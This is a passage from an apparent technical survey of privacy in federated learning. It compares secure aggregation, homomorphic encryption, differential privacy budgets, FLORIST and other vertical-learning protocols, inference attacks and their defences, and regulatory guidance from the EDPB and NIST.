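Suppose four hospitals want the sum of their updates to carry noise with a standard deviation of 10. Each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, instead of the 10 it would add in ordinary local DP, and the masks ensure that the server receives only the sum. With 10,000 phones, each would add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

Such a small share protects very little by itself, so this design relies on the masks far more than ordinary local DP, in which each client adds the full amount of noise. If a malicious server isolates a phone by sending clients different models, it receives that phone's update with noise of 0.1 instead of 10. Clients that collude with the server can also leave out their shares. If one of the four hospitals does so, the total noise falls from 10 to about 8.7. Each hospital can prepare for this by adding somewhat more than its share.

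### Training on an encrypted model

Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, go further and hide the model during training with homomorphic encryption, which lets computers calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Their method has five steps.

1. Each client creates one share of a secret key. Nobody can decrypt anything unless every client cooperates.
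2. The server sends an encrypted model to the clients it has chosen for the round. They train it on their own records without being able to read it.
3. The server combines the encrypted updates into the next encrypted model.
4. If the clients want to check progress, the server adds noise to a copy of the model, and they decrypt the copy together. Training continues from the original, which has no added noise.
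5. At the end, the server adds noise to the final model, and the clients decrypt and release it.

The researchers compared this with a method in which clients add noise to every update and continue training from the noisy model. They used handwriting from 100 people, one per client, with five clients per round for 500 rounds. To estimate ε, they measured how well an attacker could tell which of two datasets a client had used. The noise level in the table is the standard deviation of the noise each client would add, and a lower test loss means a better model.

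| Method | Noise level | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every update | 0.02 | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| Encrypted, with a noisy copy inspected every round | 0.02 | 0.86 | 8.43 |
| Encrypted, with noise on the final model only | 0.02 | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| Noise on every update | 0.07 | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| Encrypted, with noise on the final model only | 0.07 | 1.09 | 4.32 |

The encrypted models are more accurate because noise from one round does not disturb the next. Encryption also limits what attackers see. In the unencrypted method, if all clients but one collude, the others can subtract their own contributions and isolate the remaining client's noisy update. With encryption, they cannot read even their own updates and see only an average of five clients. Relative to one client's contribution, the noise in that average is about 2.2 times as large as in the isolated update.

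Each inspection reveals a little more, so checking every round raised the estimated ε from 6.02 to 8.43. Once a noisy final model is released, people can query it any number of times without using more of the privacy budget. POSEIDON, an earlier encrypted system, kept the model secret and proposed adding noise to each answer, so its privacy loss grew with every query.

These values of ε are estimates based on particular attacks, and a stronger attack could raise them. They are not the guarantees that differential privacy normally provides. The main analysis also assumes that the server does not collude with clients. A colluding server could tell clients what noise it had added, and they could subtract it.

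Another obstacle is that encryption slows training. Yıldırım and colleagues needed 4,000 training runs for their estimates, so they trained without encryption and separately simulated the small errors it causes. According to an earlier report they cite, training a single image model under such encryption can take up to a week. Because every client must help to decrypt, the method would suit four hospitals with reliable connections much better than thousands of phones.

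### Defences against corrupted updates

A project may also need to protect its model from corrupted updates, whether a fault or an attacker caused them. Most defences compare the clients' separate updates and discard or limit the unusual ones. Kerkouche and colleagues note that secure aggregation generally prevents this because it hides those updates. A project may therefore have to give up secure aggregation to detect corrupted updates.

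Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* that these defences can also help one client reconstruct another's data. The attacker is a client that compares successive versions of the shared model and searches for images that would explain the change. It may also send corrupted updates. They tested the attack with ten clients on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

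A defence against corrupted updates can help this attacker in two ways. Krum, a well-known defence, picks the update most similar to its neighbours instead of averaging them all, so the shared model may change by exactly one client's update. Defences can also slow training by discarding useful updates, and reconstruction tends to work best on a poorly trained model. Even with no corrupted updates, Krum lowered the digit model's accuracy from 82.0 to 59.2 per cent.

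In some cases, the wrong defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 per cent compared with no defence. Other combinations gave better protection. When the attacker reversed the direction of its updates, a defence that takes the median value for each weight made the clothing pictures harder to reconstruct, while a different defence, DnC, made them easier to reconstruct.

During the first 20 rounds, adding more local DP noise sometimes led to more accurate reconstructions, apparently because the noise slowed training. Later, it made reconstruction harder.

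This does not show that differential privacy failed. If the stated values of ε, which were between 1.2 and 3.3, are correct, then at ε = 1.2 no attack can succeed more than about 3.3 times as often as a blind guess, setting δ aside. Yue and colleagues measured the average error per pixel, and a typical digit or shirt can score fairly well on that measure without resembling any particular training image. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be imputation. The problem with Krum exists however the images are measured, because every other client can calculate a client's update by comparing two versions of the model if the server applies that update alone instead of an average.

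## Vertical federated learning: matching records reveals membership

Before clients in vertical federated learning can train a model, they must find out which people they have in common. With the usual method, each client learns which of its customers the other also has.

### One training step between a bank and a shop

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. It knows its customers' incomes and whether they repaid earlier loans, and an online shop knows what its customers buy. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how two such parties train a model together.

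1. The bank and the shop match their customers, usually by email address or phone number.
2. For each shared customer, the shop runs its part of the model on its own data and sends the result, called an intermediate value, to the bank.
3. The bank combines this value with its own data, predicts whether the customer will default and compares the prediction with what happened.
4. The bank sends back a gradient, which tells the shop how the intermediate value should change to reduce the error. Both parties then adjust their parts of the model.

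In the simplest case, the intermediate value is a single number. If the shop sends 0.40 for a customer called Ben and the bank's data add 0.45, the total of 0.85 corresponds to a 70 per cent probability of default. Ben did default, so the gradient is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30. In larger models, the intermediate value and the gradient are lists of numbers.

Yu and colleagues consider vertical federated learning generally more exposed than horizontal. In horizontal learning, a hospital's update combines many records, while in vertical learning each intermediate value belongs to one person whom both parties can identify. The parties in vertical learning must also exchange new values for every prediction, because neither has the whole model.

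### What private set intersection reveals

Private set intersection (PSI) finds the shared customers without showing either party the rest of the other's list. A common version masks every identifier twice, once with each party's secret number. Suppose Ben's email address becomes the number 2, and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The bank raises 2 to its secret power, 5, and gets 32, which leaves 9. The shop raises 9 to its own secret power, 3, and gets 729, which leaves 16. If the shop goes first, it gets 8, which the bank also turns into 16. The parties can therefore compare doubly masked lists without seeing each other's identifiers. Real systems use far larger numbers, and cryptographers consider the resulting masks infeasible to undo.

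Suppose the bank's customers are Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, and the shop's are Ben, Dev and Eve. The bank tracks which doubly masked value belongs to which of its customers, so it learns that Ben and Dev use the shop and that Ana and Carla do not. It does not learn about Eve. The shop has sent no information about purchases, but it has revealed part of its customer list.

This may be harmless if the bank's partner is an ordinary shop, but if the partner were a clinic for a particular disease, the bank would learn which of its customers were patients there. *IDCloak* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that matching can disclose a hospital's patient list to its partners.

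In vertical federated learning, every party already knows whose records are in the training data, as Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*. Only outsiders would have to infer membership from the model, as they do in horizontal federated learning.

Private set intersection (PSI) remains the usual first step, according to *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning. Even designs with strong protection during training may still reveal membership at this step. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), for example, requires differential privacy for everything its servers release but treats record matching as a separate problem.

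### FLORIST: training on the union

*Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposed FLORIST, a method that hides which customers the parties share. The parties train on everyone who appears on either list (the union) and fill in missing data with synthetic values.

| Person | Bank supplies | Shop supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Real label | Invented features |
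| Ben | Real label | Real features |
| Carla | Real label | Invented features |
| Dev | Real label | Real features |
| Eve | Invented label | Real features |

The parties need a common code for each person that does not reveal who is on both lists. FLORIST creates these codes with two layers of masks.

1. Each party masks and shuffles its list and sends it to the other, which adds its own mask and shuffles again. Ben's entries on the two lists now have the same code, but the shuffling has separated them from his name.
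2. The bank merges the lists and removes duplicates. Each party then adds a second layer of masks and shuffles the codes again.
3. To find Ana's final code, the bank sends her identifier to the shop under a temporary mask. The shop adds its masks and returns the result, and the bank completes the code. The shop finds its own customers' codes in the same way.

The second layer is necessary because the bank has seen the shop's list with only the first layer applied. If the bank knew Ben's first-layer code, it could search that list for the code.

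At the end, the bank knows the codes for Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, and sees one more that belongs to somebody else. It cannot tell from the codes which of its four customers also use the shop. Sun and colleagues prove this for honest-but-curious parties, assuming the masks are secure.

### What the set sizes reveal

The protocol still reveals the size of each list and of the union. The bank can calculate that 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 of its four customers use the shop, so without other information each has a 50 per cent chance of using it. If 9,900 of a bank's 10,000 customers used the shop, the bank could be 99 per cent sure that any given customer did.

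The bank can learn more by repeating the matching. If it removes Ben from its list, matches again, and the number of shared customers falls from two to one, Ben must be a customer of the shop. Testing half the list at a time is faster, because if a half has no matches, nobody in it is a customer of the shop.

Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied how much attackers could learn from intersection sizes in three realistic scenarios. Their attacks identified, on average, between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other party's set. In a contact-tracing scenario, an attacker who knew which kinds of people were more likely to be members found 25.9 tokens belonging to infected patients in 135 runs.

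Protocols that publish the union itself, rather than codes, are much weaker. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find every shared customer in only two runs. Suppose the bank first enters only Ana and Ben. The union is Ana, Ben, Dev and Eve, so Dev must be on the shop's list. The bank then enters Carla and Dev, and Ben appears in the result, so he must be on the shop's list too.

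FLORIST prevents this attack by publishing only codes, but the attacks on set sizes still apply. Those attacks need more runs, so the parties could agree to match their lists only once. This would be harder in a project that retrains its model every month with new customers. Raguso and colleagues warn that limiting the number of runs and checking the parties' inputs may not be enough.

### Making the invented data look real

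Hiding the matches is useless if the bank can recognise the shop's invented data. Sun and colleagues tested this on two large public datasets of advertising clicks, Criteo and Avazu, using a standard outlier-detection method. The method finds the direction in which a batch's intermediate values vary most and measures how far each value lies from the average in that direction. The table shows its AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing) when half of the shop's data were invented.

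| How the shop fills the gaps | Criteo | Avazu |
|---|---|---|
| Random intermediate values centred on zero | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Random intermediate values with a realistic mean and spread | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Features copied from a random real customer | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Random values are easy to detect because they lack the patterns found in real data. For example, people who buy nappies often buy baby food too, and such correlations affect several numbers in the intermediate value at once. Giving each random number a realistic mean and spread does not reproduce these correlations.

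FLORIST therefore copies the features of real customers. This works best if people who use only the bank have similar shopping habits to the shop's customers, which Sun and colleagues assume. In their tests, the bank had labels but no features of its own. A real bank that knew its customers' ages might notice that the purchases attributed to a 70-year-old looked like those of a young parent.

Copying also has a weakness that the outlier test was not designed to find. If the shop copies Dev's features for Ana and both are in the same batch, the bank normally receives two identical intermediate values and can suspect that at least one is invented. This would rarely happen in the Criteo test, which used batches of 8,192 from about four million training records. In a project with 5,000 customers, everyone might be in the same batch.

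The bank must also invent labels for people it does not know, such as Eve. Sun and colleagues use the more common label, which in this example would be "did not default". The shop could distinguish the resulting gradients from real ones with an AUC of 0.58 on Criteo and 0.56 on Avazu.

The extra negative labels make the model underestimate risk, but the bank can correct for this. If it has real labels for 80 per cent of the codes, a customer with a true risk of 30 per cent would receive a prediction of about 24 per cent. Dividing by 0.8 restores the correct figure.

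### The cost in accuracy

Sun and colleagues compared FLORIST with training only on the records PSI would provide, those with real data from both parties. The table shows how much FLORIST changed the model's AUC when each party invented the same share of its data.

| Share invented by each party | Criteo | Avazu |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.08% | −0.07% |
| 25% | −0.41% | −0.41% |
| 50% | −1.26% | −1.14% |
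| 75% | −3.08% | −3.78% |
| 95% | −5.12% | −11.71% |

The loss is small if the lists overlap substantially. When 50 per cent of the records on each side were not real, only a quarter were real on both sides, and the AUC fell by little more than 1 per cent. At 95 per cent, only one record in 400 was real on both sides. The choice of labels also suits advertising, where most people do not click, better than tasks with several equally common outcomes.

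*Data Privatization in Vertical Federated Learning with Client-wise Missing Problem* (2025) handles records that some parties lack by generating artificial data from a statistical model. Unlike FLORIST, it gives a formal guarantee of differential privacy.

### More data cross between the parties

FLORIST hides membership at the cost of sending more information derived from people's features. Suppose the bank has 100,000 customers and the shop has 50,000, of whom 20,000 use both. With PSI, the shop sends 20,000 intermediate values in each pass through the data. With FLORIST, it sends 130,000:

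- 20,000 for the shared customers, as before
- 30,000 for people who use only the shop, whose data would otherwise never have left it
- 80,000 for people who use only the bank, calculated from copies of real customers' features

An intermediate value can reveal the features it was computed from. *BVFLMSP* (2026), which combines different kinds of medical data to predict survival, considers an honest-but-curious server that trains a second neural network to reconstruct features from intermediate values. The attack resembles gradient inversion, except that the server starts from one person's intermediate value. *CausShield* (2026) proposes a defence against such attacks on images.

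If the bank could do this to the shop's intermediate values, it might recover Eve's purchases, though it would not know her name. It might also recover Dev's purchases from Ana's code and wrongly attribute them to Ana. FLORIST therefore leaves the bank less certain whose features it has recovered, but exposes more people's features to the attempt.

### Reading labels from gradients

The shop can also learn the bank's labels. In the single-number example, it received a gradient of −0.30 for Ben. The shop can infer from the minus sign that Ben defaulted, as in the earlier example of the woman who relapsed.

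Larger models do not necessarily prevent this. *LEA* (2026) lists attacks that use the length or direction of each gradient against models with two possible outcomes. *LADSG* (2025) describes another attack, in which the shop adds a classifier to its own part of the model and trains it on a few customers whose labels it knows. In earlier work, labels for 0.08 per cent of the training records were enough for this attack. The shop can also exaggerate its own training steps, so that the joint model relies more on the shop's data and the shop's part learns more about the labels. *LEA* proposes an attack that needs no known labels.

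Label inference can also undo FLORIST's protection of membership. When the bank invents a label, it always uses "did not default", so any label of "defaulted" must be real. If the shop correctly infers that Ben's label is "defaulted", it also learns that he is a customer of the bank. The outlier test's AUC of 0.58 does not rule this out, because an attack designed to infer labels might do much better.

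Sun and colleagues also tried drawing each invented label at random, using the model's prediction as the probability. This avoided the problem and lowered the shop's AUC to 0.51 on Criteo and 0.50 on Avazu, but the model was less accurate.

### Joining records without seeing the matches

Newer protocols avoid invented data by keeping the joined records secret from both parties. *Bifrost* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits every value in the joined table into two random-looking shares. If the arithmetic wraps around at 100 and Ben's record contains 61, the bank might receive 85 and the shop 76. The shares add up to 161, which wraps around to 61, but neither share reveals anything alone.

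Bifrost first masks and shuffles the identifiers so that the parties can find matching positions without knowing who is in them. It then shuffles the features in the same way and gives each party its shares of the matching rows. The parties learn how many customers they have in common, but not which ones. They can then train a model on the shares with cryptographic methods that keep the values hidden, without exchanging readable intermediate values or gradients.

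Matching a dataset of 32,561 records with 123 features took about eight seconds, not counting preparation. But one training pass of a logistic regression model took about two hours, and training a large neural network would be far slower. The parties also have to generate random numbers in advance, which took more than three hours on average across eight datasets. The model's accuracy was within half a percentage point of what ordinary training achieved.

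Bifrost works for two parties. IDCloak provides similar protection for larger groups, even if all but one party collude, and Chen, Lin and colleagues tested it with up to six parties. Both assume that every party follows the protocol. Bifrost also reveals the number of matches, so repeated runs could still expose individual customers.

### Inferring features from predictions

Even perfect secrecy during training does not protect the people the finished model makes predictions about. Luo and colleagues assume that the bank sees only its own data, the finished model and the probability the model assigns to each possible outcome.

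For logistic regression, the bank can sometimes calculate the other party's data exactly. The model gives each outcome a score, which is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, and converts the scores to probabilities. If v₁ and v₂ are the probabilities of two outcomes and z₁ and z₂ are their scores, then

ln v₁ − ln v₂ = z₁ − z₂

The bank knows the weights and its own features, so only the other party's features are unknown. A model with c possible outcomes provides c − 1 equations in those unknowns. If at most c − 1 features are unknown, the bank can normally solve for all of them.

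In Luo and colleagues' example, a 25-year-old with an income of 2,000 applies for a credit card. A financial technology company holds two more facts: the applicant has 8,000 on deposit and makes three online purchases on average. The model has three outcomes, with probabilities of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. After subtracting the effect of age and income, the bank has two equations:

0.0003 × deposit + 0.01 × purchases = 2.434

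−0.0002 × deposit + 0.03 × purchases = −1.511

The solution is a deposit of 8,012 and 3.05 purchases, with small errors due to rounding. On a real dataset with 11 outcomes, the attack recovered ten unknown features exactly. The bank calculates the values from the applicant's own prediction rather than imputing them.

With a decision tree, the bank can rule out branches that do not fit its own data or the predicted outcome. In another example, this leaves only one path, which shows that the applicant's deposit is above 5,000.

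For more complex models, the bank can collect many predictions and train a neural network to generate values for the missing features that would lead the joint model to those predictions. In a test on bank marketing data with 40 per cent of the features unknown, the network's mean squared error was 0.122, compared with 0.246 for random guesses.

That comparison exaggerates the leak because random guesses add their own variation to the error. All features ranged from 0 to 1, so always guessing 0.5 would have reduced the error to between 0.16 and 0.18, depending on which of the two kinds of random guess the researchers used. The attack still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

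Methods that hide membership during training do not solve this problem, because the bank tells the shop which applicant it wants a prediction for. If the applicant does not use the shop, the shop can either refuse to answer, which reveals that she is not a customer, or invent data for her, which makes the prediction misleading.

### Defending the predictions

Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place made the equation-solving attack worse than random guessing, while rounding to three places had little effect. Neither level of rounding did much to stop the neural-network attack, which relies on broad patterns across many predictions. Luo and colleagues also suggest keeping the model's weights secret, although the bank might then struggle to explain why it rejected an applicant. Before they start, the parties can check that there are few possible outcomes compared with the number of features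 each contributes.

Luo and colleagues reject differential privacy as a way to hide an applicant's data from someone who sees the prediction, because the model would have to give nearly the same prediction for everyone. This is a strong objection to small values of ε, since a prediction is supposed to depend on the applicant's data.

*PRIVEE* (2025) instead disguises the probabilities before the bank receives them. In its tests, repeated queries about the same person reduced the attacker's error roughly in proportion to the number of queries, because averaging the answers removes the noise. More noise slowed the attack but did not stop it. A shop that relied on fresh noise in each answer would therefore have to limit how often the bank could ask about the same person.

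## Choosing what to protect for a given threat

Few of the designs described so far hide membership, record contents and source from every observer, and those that come close often make the model much less accurate. A project team must therefore decide which disclosures would be harmful and who could cause them. Cummings and colleagues describe an attack by nine features, including the attacker's access, prior knowledge and goal, and how often someone could succeed without seeing the model. A team can settle the most important of these in seven steps.

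### The procedure

1. Name each observer. List everyone who will see updates, intermediate values, the finished model or its answers, and note who might tamper with training.
2. Ask whether participation alone reveals something harmful. If it does, the project has to hide membership.
3. Ask what each observer already holds, including public records and data they could buy.
4. Estimate how often each observer would guess the sensitive field correctly without the model.
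5. Fix the unit of privacy, so that it covers everything that could reveal the secret.
6. Choose the least costly protection that covers the target against every observer on the list.
7. Attack the targets left unprotected. Compare the results with imputation, and look at the most exposed people as well as the average.

People can easily underestimate what observers already know about someone. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a set of de-identified medical records by matching it with the public voter list, using only sex, zip code and birth date. Most insurers and employers have all three facts, which according to a 2023 draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population.

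The guess rate in the fourth step leads directly to a privacy budget. Seeing the model can multiply the odds of a correct guess by at most e^ε when δ is 0, so the largest acceptable budget is

ε = ln(tolerated odds / odds without the model)

Suppose a project wants to keep an observer's success rate at or below 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9). For a diagnosis that 1 per cent of people have, ε can be at most 2.4. The limit is 7.0 for four digits of a licence plate and 25.5 for a record with 40 bits of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, ε can be at most 0.4 if the project tolerates a success rate of 60 per cent.

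The right unit of privacy also varies. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that individual-level protection may be too weak for household statistics and too strong for some other releases. A Facebook dataset about shared links protects single actions, such as one user viewing one post, because this needs much less noise. A person who viewed 1,000 posts therefore receives far weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

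### The designs compared

In the table, "protected" means that there is a proven limit on what the observer can learn, "partly" means that the protection depends on conditions or lacks a useful guarantee, and "exposed" means that known attacks can work. "Small ε" is about 1 and "large ε" is in the hundreds. The guarantee covers one person, and the server is honest but curious unless otherwise noted.

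| Design | Observer | Membership | Record contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated learning | Server | Exposed: it can test each update | Exposed: it can invert updates from small batches | Exposed: it knows who sent each update |
| | Clients and model users | Exposed: the model fits training records more closely | Partly: some models reveal parts of records | Partly: the model blends clients, but small groups can subtract |
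| Secure aggregation | Server | Exposed: it can test the sum | Partly: the sum mixes records, unless the server tampers | Partly: only while the same clients take part |
| | Clients and model users | Exposed: same model as without masks | Partly: same model | Partly: same model |
| Local DP, small ε | Server | Protected: clients add noise before sending | Protected: the limit on membership also limits reconstruction | Partly: a client's general traits may show through |
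| | Clients and model users | Protected: they see only noisy results | Protected: same reason | Protected, unless clients join or leave |
| Local DP, large ε | Server | Exposed: a known record stands out from the noise | Partly: only if the secret is hard to guess | Exposed: the server can test each sender's update |
| | Clients and model users | Partly: the clients' noise adds up | Partly: same reason | Partly: the model blends clients |
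| Central DP, small ε | Server | Exposed: it reads raw updates | Exposed: same reason | Exposed: same reason |
| | Clients and model users | Protected: they see only noisy results | Protected: same reason | Protected, unless clients join or leave |
| Secure aggregation and central DP, small ε | Server | Protected if the clients add the noise | Protected if the clients add the noise | Protected, unless clients join or leave |
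| | Clients and model users | Protected: they see only noisy results | Protected: same reason | Protected, unless clients join or leave |
| Vertical, intersection | Partner | Exposed: matching reveals shared customers | Exposed: intermediate values and gradients can leak | Not secret: partners agree who supplies which fields |
| Vertical, union | Partner | Partly: list sizes and labels can reveal matches | Exposed: values for more people cross over | Not secret |
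| Either vertical design | Model users | Exposed: they can test the model | Partly: predictions can reveal an applicant's data | Not secret |

In the combined design, privacy from the server depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after the masks cancel, the server first has the exact sum and can test whether known records contributed to it.

The rows for the union describe FLORIST. Bifrost and similar protocols hide more but make training much slower. A malicious server would weaken the protections in every row that relies on secure aggregation, because it could send different models to different clients.

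### A disease registry

Being in the registry reveals a patient's diagnosis, so the four hospitals have to hide membership from the institute that runs the server, from one another and from anyone who receives the model. An insurer may hold a patient's age, sex and some test results, which could be enough to check whether she is in the registry.

The insurer checks 100,000 customers, 1,000 of whom are in the registry, and wrongly flags 99 of the others. At ε = 1, it can correctly flag at most about three members, so at least 97 per cent of its flags are wrong. At ε = 8, it could flag almost all 1,000 members, and about 91 per cent of its flags would be right. The hospitals therefore need a privacy budget (ε) near 1.

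The guarantee should cover a patient and all her admissions. No hospital can see how many records a patient has elsewhere, but the hospitals can assume that nobody has records at more than two of them. Each hospital then limits a patient's influence on its update to half the normal maximum, so that her total influence stays within that maximum. Patients who attended three hospitals would receive a weaker guarantee.

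The combined design suits this case, as long as the hospitals add the noise themselves. Four institutions with good connections can also manage the extra messages.

The noise may degrade the model too much for it to be useful, as Ziller and colleagues' results for skin images at ε = 1 suggest. If the hospitals see a similar drop in performance, they could train a simpler model or recruit more hospitals. They could also keep the model inside the four hospitals, where fewer people could attack it and all of them would have a duty of confidentiality. Raising ε to 8 would be the wrong remedy because it would give up the protection this registry most needs.

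Before releasing the model, the hospitals should also test it for property inference, which a guarantee for single patients does not prevent.

### A consortium of competitors

Suppose six battery makers train a model that uses a battery's recipe to predict how quickly the battery will age. They have announced the project, so their participation is public. The harm would come if a rival learned a recipe or which company uses it. The observers are the contractor that runs the server, the other companies and any customers who later buy the model.

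The rivals know their own recipes, one another's patents and whatever they have learned by taking products apart. A recipe with 30 precisely measured ingredients is practically impossible to guess, but whether a company uses silicon in its electrodes is a yes-or-no question, and its rivals may already suspect the answer.

Hundreds of a company's recipes may share that trait, so only a privacy guarantee covering all of the company's recipes would hide it. With only six clients, that guarantee would require too much noise.

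The companies can instead hide the source as MELLODDY did, with secure aggregation, an extra mask against the server and a fixed membership. Each company can also leave out recipes that would identify it, such as those containing an additive that only it is known to buy.

A rival that already holds a recipe can still test whether another company uses it, and a customer can run a similar test on the finished model. The companies could first try these attacks on old recipes with no remaining commercial value. For each type of recipe, they should also count how many companies could plausibly have supplied it. If there are only two candidates, a rival who guesses will be right half the time even with the masks, and a company may prefer to withhold those recipes.

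### A phone keyboard

Nearly everyone with a phone uses a keyboard app, so taking part in its training reveals very little. The danger is that the company running the server, other users whose phones receive the model, or anyone who reads its weights could recover what a person typed. Text such as a common greeting is easy to guess, but a card number is almost impossible to guess.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) argues that Google's keyboard models should learn patterns that many people type, but nothing unique to one person. Google therefore protects everything a user contributes, not just single training examples. Its first production model with a formal privacy guarantee, launched in February 2022, predicts the next word in Spanish.

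Ordinary DP-SGD gets much of its protection from choosing records at random, but Google's server cannot choose phones at random because many are unavailable at any given time. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of all updates. Its privacy guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass between its turns.

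Large populations help because each phone can take part less often. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, a phone can wait at most 153 rounds between turns, so it may take part about 20 times in 3,000 rounds. With 16.6 million phones, the largest population that Xu and colleagues estimated, it needs to take part only once or twice. A timer on each phone enforces a minimum wait.

Large groups also make the noise less harmful. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones at a noise level of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones at a noise level of 7. The noise in the average update and the model's accuracy were about the same, but the noise relative to one phone's contribution was 13 times as large with the bigger group. Training first on public web pages saved about 1,000 further rounds, which also strengthened the guarantee.

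Xu and colleagues report their budgets as ρ, the measure suited to Gaussian noise. The usual conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

The table converts Google's 2022 and 2023 budgets with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, because a larger δ could allow failures among millions of users. The simple conversion formula slightly overstates ε. For comparison, the blog *Ted is writing things*, which lists uses of differential privacy, gives the settings Apple's QuickType keyboard uses to learn new words.

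| System | Unit of privacy | Privacy budget | Trust in the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, Spanish model (2022) | One user | ρ = 0.81, or ε ≈ 9.4 | It must follow the protocol and add the noise |
| Gboard, more than 20 models (2023) | One user | ρ from 0.2 to 2, or ε ≈ 4.5 to 15.6 | The same, but two models also used secure aggregation |
| Gboard, sealed hardware (2026) | One user | A third of the earlier budget in an English test | Users need not trust the operator, but must trust the hardware and published code |
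| Apple QuickType, new words | One user's data from one day | ε = 16 | None: the phone adds the noise |

Apple's budget renews each day, so a phone that contributed every day for a month could reach a total of 480. Counting new words is also easier than training a model. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls local DP for whole users impractical in federated learning on phones.

Google's guarantees are stronger than they look from ε alone. At ε = 9.4, the general formula limits an observer who starts with even odds to 99.99 per cent accuracy about membership, but because the noise is Gaussian, the limit is actually about 74 per cent at ρ = 0.81 and 84 per cent at ρ = 2. If an observer would guess a fact about someone's typing correctly 1 per cent of the time, seeing every released model could raise this to at most 15 per cent at ρ = 0.81 and 37 per cent at ρ = 2. The limit at ρ = 2 might be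 too high for a medical term.

These limits do not apply to the server. In the 2023 system, it had access to each phone's update or, for the two models with secure aggregation, the exact total. A determined phone owner could check whether their own phone masked its updates, but not what the server did.

The 2026 system changes this, because each phone checks before uploading that the programs allowed to read its data are on the public list. Daly and colleagues explain that the system also stops the operator from getting extra results by restarting a program. For example, if training releases a noisy model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can resume from round 200 or later but not earlier. A second release for an earlier round would contain different noise, and the operator could average the two.

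Because all the data is already uploaded, the program can also give every phone the same number of turns and space them as widely as possible. This scheduling accounts for part of the improvement in the budget.

A privacy guarantee for one user does not protect a secret that many users share, such as the name of an unannounced product that 500 employees type every day. It also protects a family's address less well if four relatives type it than if only one does. A keyboard maker can test for such leaks by prompting the model with the start of these phrases and comparing its completions with those of a model that never trained on them.

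### What official guidance asks for

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board considers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information.

A model passes if, for every person in the training data, the chances of extracting personal data from the model and of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including other information, time, money and current technology. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

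The EDPB's opinion covers both membership and record contents. It names membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction among the attacks that developers might test for. The list omits source inference but is open-ended. The EDPB also warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. It treats differential privacy as an important safeguard without setting a value of ε, and says that documentation should ideally include the threat model.

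The test is whether someone can obtain personal data, and it has no explicit exception for harmless facts. A keyboard model that revealed who took part might therefore not count as anonymous, even if nobody minded. The GDPR would then still apply to the model, though this would not make it illegal. A project can reasonably leave membership exposed after working through the seven steps and still have legal duties to its participants.

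The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote *Federated Learning* (2025) with Spain's data protection agency. The paper describes the technology and does not set policy. It warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous, and recommends assessing both case by case when a project begins. The attacks on models it discusses include membership inference and the reconstruction of training data, but it does not treat the source of a record as a separate secret.

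The EDPS suggests safeguards including secure aggregation, sealed hardware and differential privacy. It also mentions private set intersection as a way to compare clients' datasets when checking their quality. Hospitals should be careful with this, because matching reveals which patients they share.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the final version of SP 800-226, a general guide to differential privacy from the US standards agency NIST. The 2023 draft states the central promise that any outcome is about as likely whether or not a person contributes their data. This addresses membership directly and record contents indirectly. The promise does not mention which client supplied a record, and whether it covers this depends on the unit of privacy.

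NIST's draft presents a privacy guarantee as a pyramid. The value of ε and the unit of privacy are at the top, and they depend on correct algorithms, security, the threat model and careful data collection beneath them. A hospital with a poorly protected database gains little from a small ε, because a breach that leaks the raw data cancels the guarantee.

### The dispute over the default target

Some researchers consider membership the safest thing to protect in general, because a single guarantee then limits every attack on a record, whatever the attacker knows. A team that protects only the record's contents has to estimate what attackers know, and that estimate may be wrong.

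The privacy guarantee has to hold against what attackers may know in ten years, because a company cannot recall a model already installed on millions of phones. The history of de-identified data supports this caution. For decades, as NIST recounts, experts thought it impossible to recover enough from properly de-identified records to do serious harm. Then more data became available for matching, and attackers could identify people from those records.

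Others want the realistic threat to determine what to protect. Cummings and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows every record but one is often far too strong an assumption for choosing ε, and that learning that someone is in a dataset may not be a meaningful breach. They applied their approach to birth data that Israel's Ministry of Health released in February 2024, to help officials think about which attacks mattered. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues add that when membership is public, adjusting noise to membership attacks makes results less accurate without a meaningful benefit. A census is one example, since nearly everyone is in it but their answers can still be sensitive.

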